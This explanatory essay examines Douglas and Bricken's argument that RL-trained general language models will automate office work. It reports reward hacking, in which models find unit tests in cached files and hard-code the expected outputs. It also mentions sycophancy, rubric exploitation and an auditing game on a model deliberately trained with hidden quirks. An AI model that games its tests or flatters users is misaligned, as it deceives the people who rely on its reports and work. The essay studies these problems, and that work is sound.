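# Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken on why general models trained with reinforcement learning may win

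## Who are Douglas and Bricken, and what do they mean by reinforcement learning on a general model?

Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken are AI researchers who expect language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, to take over most white-collar work. They expect this to happen through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They also expect one broad model, trained this way on many kinds of task, to gradually reduce the need for separate models built for law, medicine or accounting.

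They made the case in two long interviews on the Dwarkesh Podcast, whose host, Dwarkesh Patel, is a friend of both. The first, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, came out in March 2024 and is about large language models (LLMs). The second, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, has most of the argument about RL and office work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Metacast, a podcast directory, lists the second interview as *How Does Claude 4 Think?* and dates it 22 May 2025.

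At the time of the first interview, Douglas worked on Gemini, Google's family of language models. He told Patel that he had worked mainly on inference, which means running a finished model, and above all on making it run faster. Bricken worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network to find out what its parts compute. By May 2025 Douglas had also moved to Anthropic and was scaling up RL, while Bricken still worked on interpretability. Douglas is therefore describing his own daily work when he talks about RL, and Bricken is describing what he finds when he looks inside the models. Neither studies labour markets, though Douglas once worked at the consultancy McKinsey, by his own account to learn what people do at work so that he could understand how to automate it.

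Anthropic sells a general model, and both men stand to gain if customers and investors believe the thesis. According to *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, Anthropic reported in its filing for a stock-market listing nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue and at least $518 billion in long-term commitments for cloud services, computing power and infrastructure. The interviews are also informal conversations among friends, in which the two men give numbers for some claims and qualify many with "I think".

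### How the training works

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 of them. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that came next in the text gets a slightly higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the token was "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 1%, the penalty is about 4.6. At 2% it is about 3.9, and at 50% about 0.7.

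Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit the model to one kind of task. A law firm might train a pre-trained model further on several thousand contracts. In 2024 Douglas suggested thinking of pre-training as leaving a bundle of latent abilities, which fine-tuning specialises for a particular use, though he was not sure how true that was. Bricken saw some support for the idea in a paper from David Bau's laboratory, in which a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems got better at keeping track of which object was in which box. He told Patel that he was not endorsing the paper.

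In RL, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating a supplied text. A scorer marks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in those that scored well. Bricken pointed out to Patel in 2025 that pre-training and RL both make small adjustments to the weights but differ in the signal. Pre-training gives a dense reward, with some signal at every token, even when the model gave the right one a probability of only 1%. RL usually gives a sparse reward, as in his example of a game of chess, where the only signal is whether you won.

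If the model makes 40 moves and wins, it gets a single reward of 1 for the whole game. Training then makes all 40 moves a little more likely, including a blunder at move 12 that the opponent failed to punish. The blunder turns up more often in losses than in wins, but that pattern only emerges over many games. In pre-training, a 40-token sentence gives the model 40 separate corrections.

A worse problem with sparse rewards is that the model may never receive one. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the trainer collects 16 attempts before each adjustment. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^16, or about 1.6%, so in nearly every round all 16 attempts fail and there is nothing to reinforce. If the model succeeds one time in ten, the chance is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%, and learning can start.

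Both men were aware of this in 2024. Patel asked them whether one could train a whole firm of AI agents, meaning models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results, on a single signal, such as whether the firm made a profit or whether the client liked the blueprints. Douglas said that this was possible in the limit and called it the dream of reinforcement learning, but he did not expect it to be the first thing to work. If the client never likes the blueprints, the agents never receive a reward.

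Pre-training gets a model past this barrier, which is the first reason to apply RL to a broad language model rather than a blank network. Douglas recalled for Patel the learning curves in RL papers from around 2017, which stay flat for a long time while the system learns the basic mechanics of its world and then rise sharply. Language models mostly skip the flat stretch because they can already do some of the task at the start. The programs that mastered Go and chess practised against themselves, so whenever a game had a winner, one side earned a reward, however badly both had played. Office tasks don't guarantee a reward in this way, but a model that has read widely is much more likely than a blank network to stumble on an acceptable answer.

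### Who or what gives the score

The first form of RL to make a large difference to language models was RL from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they pick. Douglas says this gave models some sense of human values and taste. But he told Patel that it does not necessarily make them better at hard problems, because people are rather bad at judging which answer is better and tend to favour long ones. He had also pointed out this bias in 2024, and added that language models share it when they judge answers in place of people. A user's thumbs-up can also be a terrible signal to train on, even though it looks like a sign of a good answer. Douglas mentioned OpenAI's trouble with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

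A verifiable reward instead comes from checking whether an answer is correct. A model asked for 17 × 24 might produce two answers, one a friendly page of working that ends in 418 and the other just the number 408. A hurried human judge may well prefer the first, but a program that compares the final number with the right one always scores the first 0 and the second 1. The equivalent in software is a unit test, a short piece of code that runs the model's program on a known input and checks the output.

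Douglas was describing this change when he said in 2025 that RL in language models had "finally worked". He meant that there was now proof of an algorithm that could bring a model to the reliability and performance of a human expert, provided it had the right feedback loop. He added that this had been conclusively demonstrated in competitive programming and mathematics, and basically nowhere else. He also distinguished how intellectually difficult a task is from how long it takes. Models could already do very difficult tasks, but he saw only early, unsteady progress on long ones.

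The interview took place when the field was confident about AI progress. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recalls that OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first "reasoning" models, set off a wave of short forecasts for AGI in early 2025, but that opinion had swung sharply the other way by the second half of the year. Douglas's narrower point about mathematics and code still had support after that shift. In TWIML AI's *AI Trends 2026* (2026), a February podcast episode, the independent researcher Sebastian Raschka counted RL from verifiable rewards among the methods central to progress in those two domains, though he also discussed its shortcomings.

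Douglas says programming pulled ahead of other office work because it has built-in checks, such as whether the code compiles and passes its tests. Nothing comparable exists for a great essay. He therefore thought AI would do, or at least strongly assist, Nobel-worthy scientific work before it wrote a Pulitzer-worthy novel, since the science has more layers that someone can verify. A lot of white-collar work falls between the two. An accountant can check whether a set of accounts balances, but it may take a year to become clear whether a memo gave good advice, if it ever does.

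Patel raised a harder objection, that RL may teach a model nothing new. He cited a paper from Tsinghua University in which a base model, which had only been pre-trained, could answer questions as well as the RL-trained version if given enough tries. For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If RL raises its success rate from 2% to 80%, the model becomes far more useful, but one could say it already had the skill.

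Douglas replied that he was pretty sure the researchers had used Llama and Qwen models, and that they had probably spent far less computing power on RL than had gone into the base models. He also pointed out that the Go and chess programs of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, learned from RL alone to play better than any human. Those programs show that RL can add knowledge when the signal is as clean as the result of a game, but not whether office tasks can supply such a signal. Bricken's answer seems better for present purposes. He said that real tasks allow so many possible actions that getting a model to home in on the reasonable ones is a large part of what anybody wants from it. For example, an employer who has to read 100 drafts to find the good one is still doing much of the work.

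Douglas pointed out, unprompted, that models find ways to pass even clean checks without doing the work. Suppose a unit test gives a sorting program the list 3, 1, 2 and checks that it returns 1, 2, 3. A model that can find out what the test contains may write a program that always returns 1, 2, 3 and get a perfect score. Douglas said that models do this in practice, looking through cached files to find the test and then hard-coding the expected values. RL reinforces this trick just as it would an honest solution. He still thought such rewards were much closer to the truth than human preference. But when Patel asked how a habit of faking unit tests could become dangerous, Douglas answered that the model learns a broader lesson, which is to get the reward. He expected training to move within a year or two to much longer tasks, perhaps as open-ended as making money on the internet, where the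 score is easy to read and a model could misbehave in a great many ways.

### Two claims that can come apart

A general model is trained on many kinds of material and used for many kinds of work. People use the same version of Claude to draft a letter and to debug a program, for example. A specialised model is built or fine-tuned for a single domain, such as law, chess or protein structure. In 2024 Bricken suggested to Patel that the agents in an AI firm could be smaller, cheaper models, each fine-tuned for its task. Douglas agreed that fine-tuning and differences in size mattered a great deal at the time, but he could imagine both disappearing, leaving one model that uses as much computation as a task needs and adapts to the job using the documents it is given.

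Douglas and Bricken claim that AI will automate most white-collar jobs, and that general models will do it. Douglas describes a "drop-in white collar worker", an AI that could take over a remote office job much as a new employee would.

Douglas and Bricken could be right that models will take over office work but wrong that general models will beat specialized ones, or the reverse. In the first case, a bank in 2030 might employ no clerks but run separate models for loan files, tax and complaints, each trained only for that purpose. In the second, a single general model might outperform every legal and medical model on the market but lose track of any project that lasts more than two days, so firms would keep their staff. Evidence for one claim is therefore weak evidence for the other, and an excellent score in a programming contest does not settle either.

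The word "general" is also ambiguous. A company could train one model on ten thousand office tasks and sell it as general even if it had learned each task separately. Generalisation means success on tasks the model was not trained on, including by carrying skill over from one domain to another. Douglas expects it to grow as companies put more computing power into RL, much as he thinks it grew between GPT-2 and GPT-4. In the same 2025 conversation, Bricken said that white-collar automation would come even if people had to spoon-feed the models every task. If he is right, poor generalisation would make automation slower and more expensive but would not prevent it.

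## Why would one general model beat many specialised ones?

In 2024 neither Douglas nor Bricken thought that a single model would run an AI firm at first. In that year's interview, *How LLMs actually think*, Patel asked whether such a firm would be many agents talking to one another or one model that used more computation for bigger jobs. He leaned towards one model. Human firms split up work partly because nobody can keep it all in mind, so one engineer looks after the part of a website that visitors see and another the servers. A model with a long context, meaning it can take in a lot of text at once, could read the code for both. Patel also pointed out that customers already used the same GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model, for every kind of work.

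Douglas expected separate agents in the near term because people would want isolated parts they could trust, instruct and improve. This is a good reason to divide up the work, but it gives little reason to use different models. A bank could run ten copies of one general model, give each its own instructions and permissions, and check its output. Only Bricken's suggestion of a small fine-tuned model for each task would favour specialised models.

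Douglas thought long context might eventually make even this fine-tuning unnecessary. He described a test in which a model learned an obscure human language from material in its context. The model could not translate the language beforehand, and afterwards it did better than a human expert could after a couple of months. A company might likewise give a general model its manuals and past cases instead of training a new model on them.

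A general model may also contain specialised parts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, which researchers call experts. Patel had read that the French company Mistral found no chemistry or physics expert in its model Mixtral. Douglas mentioned a Google image model with an expert that clearly specialised in dogs, and thought Mistral might have categorised topics in a way that hid the specialisation. If he is right, training leads different parts of a single model to specialise.

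### The precedent of GPT-2 and GPT-4

In 2025 Patel asked whether it still made sense to talk about the general intelligence of models trained with RL, or whether everything now depended on the domain, since these models were excellent where they had practised and much weaker elsewhere. Douglas said that people had asked the same question about models the size of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Fine-tuning made those models dramatically better at a chosen task, but GPT-4, trained on a much wider variety of material with far more computation, did better across those tasks than the smaller fine-tuned models. He expected the same to happen with RL as companies used more computing power for it, and thought that this would be "extremely obvious soon".

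GPT-4 was both broader and far bigger than the models it beat, so this precedent doesn't show how much breadth alone contributes. A better test would be to fine-tune GPT-4 for law and compare it with ordinary GPT-4 on legal questions, and the fine-tuned version might well win. The precedent does show how quickly a specialised model can go out of date. Suppose fine-tuning adds 10 points to a model's score on a legal test, and each new generation of general models adds 15. A law firm that fine-tunes this year's model will be 5 points behind next year's general one, and will have to pay for fine-tuning again to get back in front.

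Bricken was more cautious about how far RL had got. He gave the example of backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. Models start to do this during RL on harder tasks, but he told Patel that it was "not generalizing incredibly well" so far.

### Does practice in one domain help in another?

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), the paper from David Bau's group that Bricken brought up in 2024, has an example of skill carrying over from one task to another. The researchers gave Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, a description of what was in each of seven boxes and then asked about one of them. Guessing would give the right object 14% of the time. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time, though that fine-tuning had nothing to do with boxes. A version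 fine-tuned on chat conversations was right only 67% of the time.

In Llama-7B, the researchers found 72 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, that could do the task alone as well as the whole model. The same 72 heads scored 72% or 73% in the two arithmetic models, so most of the skill still depended on components formed in pre-training. When the researchers copied the output of one group of heads from an arithmetic model into the original, the original performed as well as the arithmetic model. Arithmetic training had improved an existing mechanism, which fits Douglas's idea that pre-training leaves latent abilities. But the study covered only one task, and the training was fine-tuning, not RL.

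The evidence on whether gains from RL carry over to other domains is mixed. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available RL-trained models with the versions they started from, using 16 tests that included mathematics, code, law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains the models were trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. One coding model gained about 30 points in coding and lost about 23 in other domains.

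Those 18 models differed in many ways, so the researchers also trained three copies of one small model under identical conditions, each on 40,000 problems. One copy practised mathematics, one code, and one more knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on mathematics improved code and vice versa, and training on the knowledge-heavy subjects improved both, but training on mathematics or code did little for law, finance or medicine. That last result complicates Douglas and Bricken's argument, because RL had succeeded in mathematics and code, while law and finance are closer to what most office workers do.

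Results from other small experiments conflict, even on mathematics and code. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made coding worse. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters (weights) trained on games and did poorly at them, but improved by 21.8% on algebra.

A general model may not need much of this transfer, because its developer can train it on every domain at once. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on a mix of domains produced a model that matched or beat those trained on one domain each. Performance in mathematics, code and science also improved with training in other domains, whereas performance in logic, simulation and data tables improved mainly with training in the same domain. This evidence is more relevant to the choice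 between one model and many than the transfer experiments are. A developer with exercises for ten domains apparently loses little performance by training one model on all of them, and has only that model to maintain.

These models are all much smaller than commercial ones, so they can't show what happens with the amount of RL Douglas has in mind. Hu and colleagues cite scores for three general models: 100% for Gemini 3 Pro on a mathematics competition, 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a software test and about 93% for GPT-5.2 Pro on graduate-level science questions. But the companies that make these models don't publish what they trained them on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success comes from generalisation and how much from training in each domain.

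### What does pre-training contribute, and what does RL add?

Patel also asked Douglas and Bricken why language models should be different from AlphaZero, a comparison he had heard from two earlier guests, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, could explore and reached a very high level, but it was not a "baby AGI" that needed only a few finishing touches. Douglas answered that RL works unusually well in two-player games where both sides see the whole board. He said AlphaZero had no general understanding of language or the world, so on real tasks it lacked the "first rung" of the ladder that pre-training gives a language model.

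Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much earlier exposure to a subject RL needs to build on. They used tiny models and artificial arithmetic stories, so they knew exactly what each model had read. In one experiment they varied how much of the pre-training material used a particular setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that setting made up none of the material, or only 0.1%, RL could not get the model to apply its arithmetic there. With 1% it could, even on the hardest problems. If real models behave like this, one that has read a little about everything is a much better starting point for RL than one that has read only about chess.

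The same researchers pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL on problems in that range made the model answer correctly more often but did not let it solve anything new. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, improved its results on those and on problems with 15 to 20. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar limit. A model that knew the separate steps of a calculation but had never seen them chained together gained nothing from RL on chains of three to five steps. After it had seen two-step examples, RL extended the skill to the longer chains.

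The Tsinghua paper that Patel cited in 2025 reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that current RL adds no new reasoning ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But given 128 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has about a 92% chance of solving the second, which the RL-trained model will never solve.

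Yue and colleagues found this crossover in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. In another training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success, because when the researchers read the base model's working on 25 questions it rarely answered correctly, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of them.

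Douglas guessed correctly that the models came from the Llama and Qwen families. His objection that the researchers used too little computing power for RL still stands, because the paper doesn't settle whether much more RL would change the result. Collecting 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still did better when both had many tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found the same pattern in a newer model with 14 billion parameters. After 200 training steps, its accuracy on a single attempt had risen by 2.1 percentage points, but its success rate within 64 attempts had fallen from 66.7% to 63.3%. So few steps can't answer Douglas's objection either. RL seems to affect the recall of stored facts similarly. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), it made facts easier to recall in a few tries, but the advantage shrank as the number of tries approached 256.

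Agents may be an exception, since they can use the result of one search to decide on the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used RL to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that required searching. They then tested it on 100 questions that needed two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of searching, the base model could solve 77 and the RL-trained model 81. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the base model couldn't, but failed one that the base model could solve. This is weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time even if RL made no difference.

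The same study gives firmer evidence that RL trains a better specialist than imitation does. A copy of the model trained to imitate expert searches for the same 200 questions solved only 73 of the 100 test questions. The RL-trained copy solved nine questions that the imitation-trained copy missed, and missed only one that it solved. But practice at searching did not improve the model's mathematics. The base model and the RL-trained copy each solved 84 of 100 problems.

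*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the question unresolved, though it suggests that RL may produce new behaviour near the edge of what a model can already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary RL gets stuck there because every attempt at problems just out of reach fails and so earns no reward. If RL mostly brings out abilities gained in pre-training, it makes sense to start from a model trained on a wide range of text. But in that case, RL on mathematics will not teach a model to draft contracts. Its pre-training has to include text about contracts, and it probably needs RL on contracts too.

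### Shared concepts and the interpretability agent

Interpretability, Bricken's field, provides a different kind of evidence. Its researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time, and the model then translated the result into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, also found highly similar features across languages in models they had trained themselves.

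Douglas found the effect of size striking, because a larger model has more room to keep its languages apart. Bricken's explanation was that a model with too few parameters has to cram in what it learns and may have no space for deep, broad generalisations. He compared a model of about 2 trillion parameters with the human brain, which he estimated has 30 to 300 trillion synapses, though he did not know how to convert between parameters and synapses. If he is right, larger models should gain more from broad training than small ones, and the small-scale RL experiments may understate how well skills carry over.

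But languages are an easy case, since "large" and the French "grand" mean nearly the same thing. Tax law and marketing do not translate into each other. Even within one subject, knowledge can fail to transfer. Claude, for example, has learned to do addition and to explain addition as two separate skills. When it adds 36 and 59, one path in the network estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit. When someone asks how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1, as a school textbook would.

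Douglas's best example of generalisation was an agent that Bricken had developed at Anthropic. Another team had trained a model to misbehave and challenged colleagues to find out what was wrong with it. The model had been trained on fake news articles that described 52 bad habits of AI systems, such as recommending chocolate in recipes, and it adopted those habits because it identified itself as an AI. Human teams had three days, and one succeeded in 90 minutes. Bricken's agent, a version of Claude with the interpretability team's tools, also solved the puzzle. It found a feature connected with chocolate, asked the model what to put in tomato soup, got the answer "chocolate" and kept testing.

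When Bricken said that backtracking was generalising poorly, Douglas replied that nobody had used RL to train Claude for this kind of investigation. The work draws on programming, scientific reasoning and a feel for language, so it is a reasonable example of a model combining skills from different domains. But it is one exercise inside one company, and Bricken gave Patel no success rate. Claude may also have been trained heavily on the programming part. Nobody built a specialised model for comparison, so the exercise shows that a general model can do unfamiliar work, but not that it does this work better than a specialist would.

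### Where specialised models have lost ground, and where they may last

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, allows a more direct comparison between specialised and general models. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, enough for silver. People first had to translate the problems into a computer-checkable formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later an advanced version of Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both worked from the problems in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits.

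This is roughly what Douglas had predicted two months earlier, but the comparison is not strictly between specialised and general systems. AlphaProof combined a pre-trained language model with the learning method from AlphaZero, and Google gave the Gemini version extra training on mathematical problem-solving. The 2025 models also had the benefit of another year of progress. Still, Google switched from its specialised systems to its general model for the next contest and did better. Mathematics is also where RL has its cleanest rewards, so general models may overtake specialised ones more slowly in other fields.

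Douglas told Patel that in 2025 almost all the big robotics companies still divided the work between a large model that understands images and language and makes plans, and a smaller one that controls movement about 60 times a second. The small model therefore has about 17 milliseconds for each command, a limit that is hard for a very large network to meet. Douglas also thought robotics companies could not afford to train the big model themselves. He called himself "a bit of an end-to-end maxi", meaning he would prefer one model to handle everything from what the robot sees to how it moves. He expected the difference between big and small models to disappear eventually, but gave no date. Language models could already use more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens, but a robot catching a falling cup does not have time for that.

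Specialised models are also strong where the output is not language. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, takes in a protein's chemical sequence and produces the positions of its atoms. In 2024 Bricken described its design as very intricate, with a module that refines its own solution over several passes. Nothing in the story of GPT-2 and GPT-4 suggests that a model trained mostly on text would predict protein shapes better. A general model could instead use AlphaFold as a tool, as a biologist does, running the project and leaving the hardest calculation to AlphaFold.

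In office work, the best argument for small specialised agents is Bricken's from 2024, that they are cheaper to run. Suppose a company sorts a million invoices a month, at 2 cents each with a general model or a tenth of a cent each with a small fine-tuned one. The monthly bill is $20,000 with the general model and $1,000 with the small one. If both make few enough mistakes, the company gains nothing from the general model's knowledge of medicine and poetry. But the small model may still depend on a large one for its skill. Yue and colleagues found that a small model could learn to solve problems it previously couldn't by training on solutions that a stronger model had written.

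## Would office work be automated even if models generalised poorly?

Bricken's remark about spoon-feeding the models every task was part of a fallback argument that doesn't depend on models generalising. Late in the 2025 interview, he told Patel that white-collar work is so valuable, and data on it easy enough to collect, that he would expect it to be automated within five years even if AI progress stopped. Douglas agreed. He didn't expect progress to stop, but he thought the algorithms of 2025 would be enough if companies had the right data, and that the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries.

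### What it costs to teach a job

Much of this data now comes as RL environments, practice settings that each combine a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to score the result. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments for an article published by Epoch AI, a research group. Several of them said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack, the office messaging program, can cost around $300,000.

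Training on each task also takes computing power. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize assumes 64 attempts at a task per training run, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million. That costs $480 per run, or $2,400 if five runs use the task. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has an interest in making them look cheap compared with computing power.

Suppose that teaching a model either of two invented jobs requires 10,000 tasks at $2,000 each, computing power at $2,400 per task, and copies of 20 office programs at $300,000 each, for a total of $50 million. The first job employs 200,000 people on $50,000 a year. If the model can replace half of them, at a running cost of $10,000 per person a year, it saves $4 billion a year and pays for its training in less than a week. The second job employs only 200 people, on $100,000 a year. Replacing half of them at the same running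 cost saves $9 million a year, so the training takes more than five years to pay off, and the rules or the software may well have changed by then.

This calculation doesn't favour a general model, because an insurer could spend the $50 million on a model that only handles claims. But if the copies of office programs already exist, and a model that has learned other jobs needs only 1,000 new tasks to learn the rare job, the training costs $4.4 million and pays off in about six months.

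Companies with specialised models can share the software copies too. A speaker from Mercor, which sells training data, says in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* that its customers include both the leading AI laboratories and companies such as Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers. A general model gains an advantage only if learning one job reduces the practice it needs for the next, and the evidence on that is mixed.

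The market for environments has grown quickly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counted more than 35 companies selling them and reported that OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, enough for 50 jobs at the invented rate of 10,000 tasks per job. Teaching 1,000 jobs this way would cost $50 billion, including the computing power. That is still small compared with the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year, according to Patel (2025) in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*.

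Companies may find it harder to get good training data than to pay for it. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts to write tasks isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher complained that some copies of websites are too buggy to train on. The tasks also have to be difficult but not impossible, and several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at the start. So Bricken seems right that companies can afford the data, but too optimistic about how easy it is to collect.

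### Which work can a trainer score?

A company can spend its training budget on experts who divide a task into steps and mark each one, or on computing power that lets the model keep trying until it reaches a good result. Patel expected expert guidance to make more sense for models than for people, since every copy of a model benefits from the same lesson. Douglas replied that companies were spending far more on computing than on human guidance. Otherwise, he said, Scale AI, a supplier of training data, would have revenue of around $10 billion. That balance seems to have lasted. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic discussed with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026, though OpenAI is the larger company.

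Letting the model keep trying works better when the final result is easy to judge, and Douglas thought this was often true of long tasks. It is easy to check whether a finished website works, stays online and pleases its visitors, even when it is hard to say whether one early decision about it was right. Douglas suggested that pre-training on recordings of office workers' screens could help the model reach a final result, and would let trainers set quite different RL tasks.

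Patel asked whether longer tasks would slow progress, since each attempt takes more computing power. Bricken thought models could rehearse the hard parts separately, as people do. Douglas accepted that some feedback is slow whatever the budget, because cells in a biology experiment take time to grow. He expected companies to run many attempts in parallel, but a thousand simultaneous month-long experiments still take a month, so a model that waits for their results can adjust its approach only 12 times a year.

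### Marking by written criteria

Many office tasks have no single right answer, but an examiner can still mark them against a list of criteria. When Patel asked for public evidence that RL on mathematics and code carries over to other fields, Douglas pointed to HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI had just published. According to *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025), the test has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 marking criteria, which 262 doctors from 60 countries developed. The news site TechRound reports that an answer can earn up to 10 points on each criterion, or lose points if it would mislead the user.

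In an invented example, a user asks about chest pain. Under the criteria, an answer earns 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and loses 8 for recommending rest. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 10 of a possible 15, or 0.67.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the answers on the medical benchmark. It agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. o3 scored 0.60 on the test, against 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Douglas concluded from this that, as a rule of thumb, a model can probably apply criteria that an ordinary person could.

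HealthBench is a test, so it doesn't show that training on such marks works, or that skill at mathematics carries over to medicine. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried such training in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had a strong model write criteria for each question, usually working from a good reference answer, and used these criteria to train a model with 7 billion parameters. That model scored 35.9% on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training, compared with 23.9% for a model trained on a judge's simple rating from 1 to 10 and 20.4% for one trained to imitate expert answers.

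Criteria written by people did no better, at 34.8%, than machine-written criteria produced with reference answers. Without reference answers, the machine-written criteria gave only 32.0%. A developer with good sample answers may therefore not need experts to write the marking scheme as well, which should make written criteria cheaper to use.

*Health-SCORE* (2026) reports gains from this kind of training but warns that models may also learn to exploit visible criteria without giving better answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which AI judges give high marks for a criterion even when the answer lacks the information or action it requires.

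In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians answered health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared their answers with those of several models. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those from GPT-5.5 Instant, a general model, above the physicians'. But answering health questions is only one part of a doctor's job, and OpenAI acknowledged when it launched HealthBench that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies. Liu and Liu also point out that most of HealthBench's conversations are synthetic, and that they are too short to cover follow-up visits or handovers between specialists.

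That one part has taken a lot of human work. OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. At a hypothetical $50 each, those reviews would cost about $35 million. A company could easily justify that expense for medicine, but not for an occupation with a few hundred workers.

Taste is harder to write down. Douglas told Patel about a friend at another AI company who tried to teach models to write and had trouble hiring writers with taste. The effort partly worked, in part because the friend involved fewer people. Douglas said this kind of training depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce. It may take a good speechwriter to recognise a good speech, whereas anyone can see that a program has created many unnecessary files.

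### Learning on the job

Patel mainly objected that people learn a job by doing it, whereas a model seems to need a purpose-built environment for each skill. He asked whether this would mean spending a decade training one small skill after another. Bricken replied that people need more teaching than we usually notice. Someone opening Photoshop for the first time will probably look for a demonstration, and employees get regular feedback from their managers. But Douglas conceded there was no evidence that models could learn from as few examples as people do.

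Patel had found that models became useful partway through a session, then lost what they had learned when it ended. Bricken asked whether the models had enough context and the tools to find more. Douglas suspected that a model would become incredible at podcast work if someone built an RL feedback loop for it, but users had no way to build one. Products instead saved written notes about the user and added them to the prompt. Douglas didn't know whether notes would be enough or whether the model's weights would have to change. Everyday feedback can also be misleading. When Claude's code is 90% right, Douglas sometimes closes the suggestion and copies out the parts he wants, which could easily look like a rejection.

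In an essay the following month, Patel (2025) quoted Bricken's fallback argument and rejected it. He had spent over a hundred hours building tools for his podcast and rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts. He compared working with them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, but he gave no calculation.

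Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this easy to use. But Greenblatt doubted that white-collar work would be automated on a massive scale without further progress.

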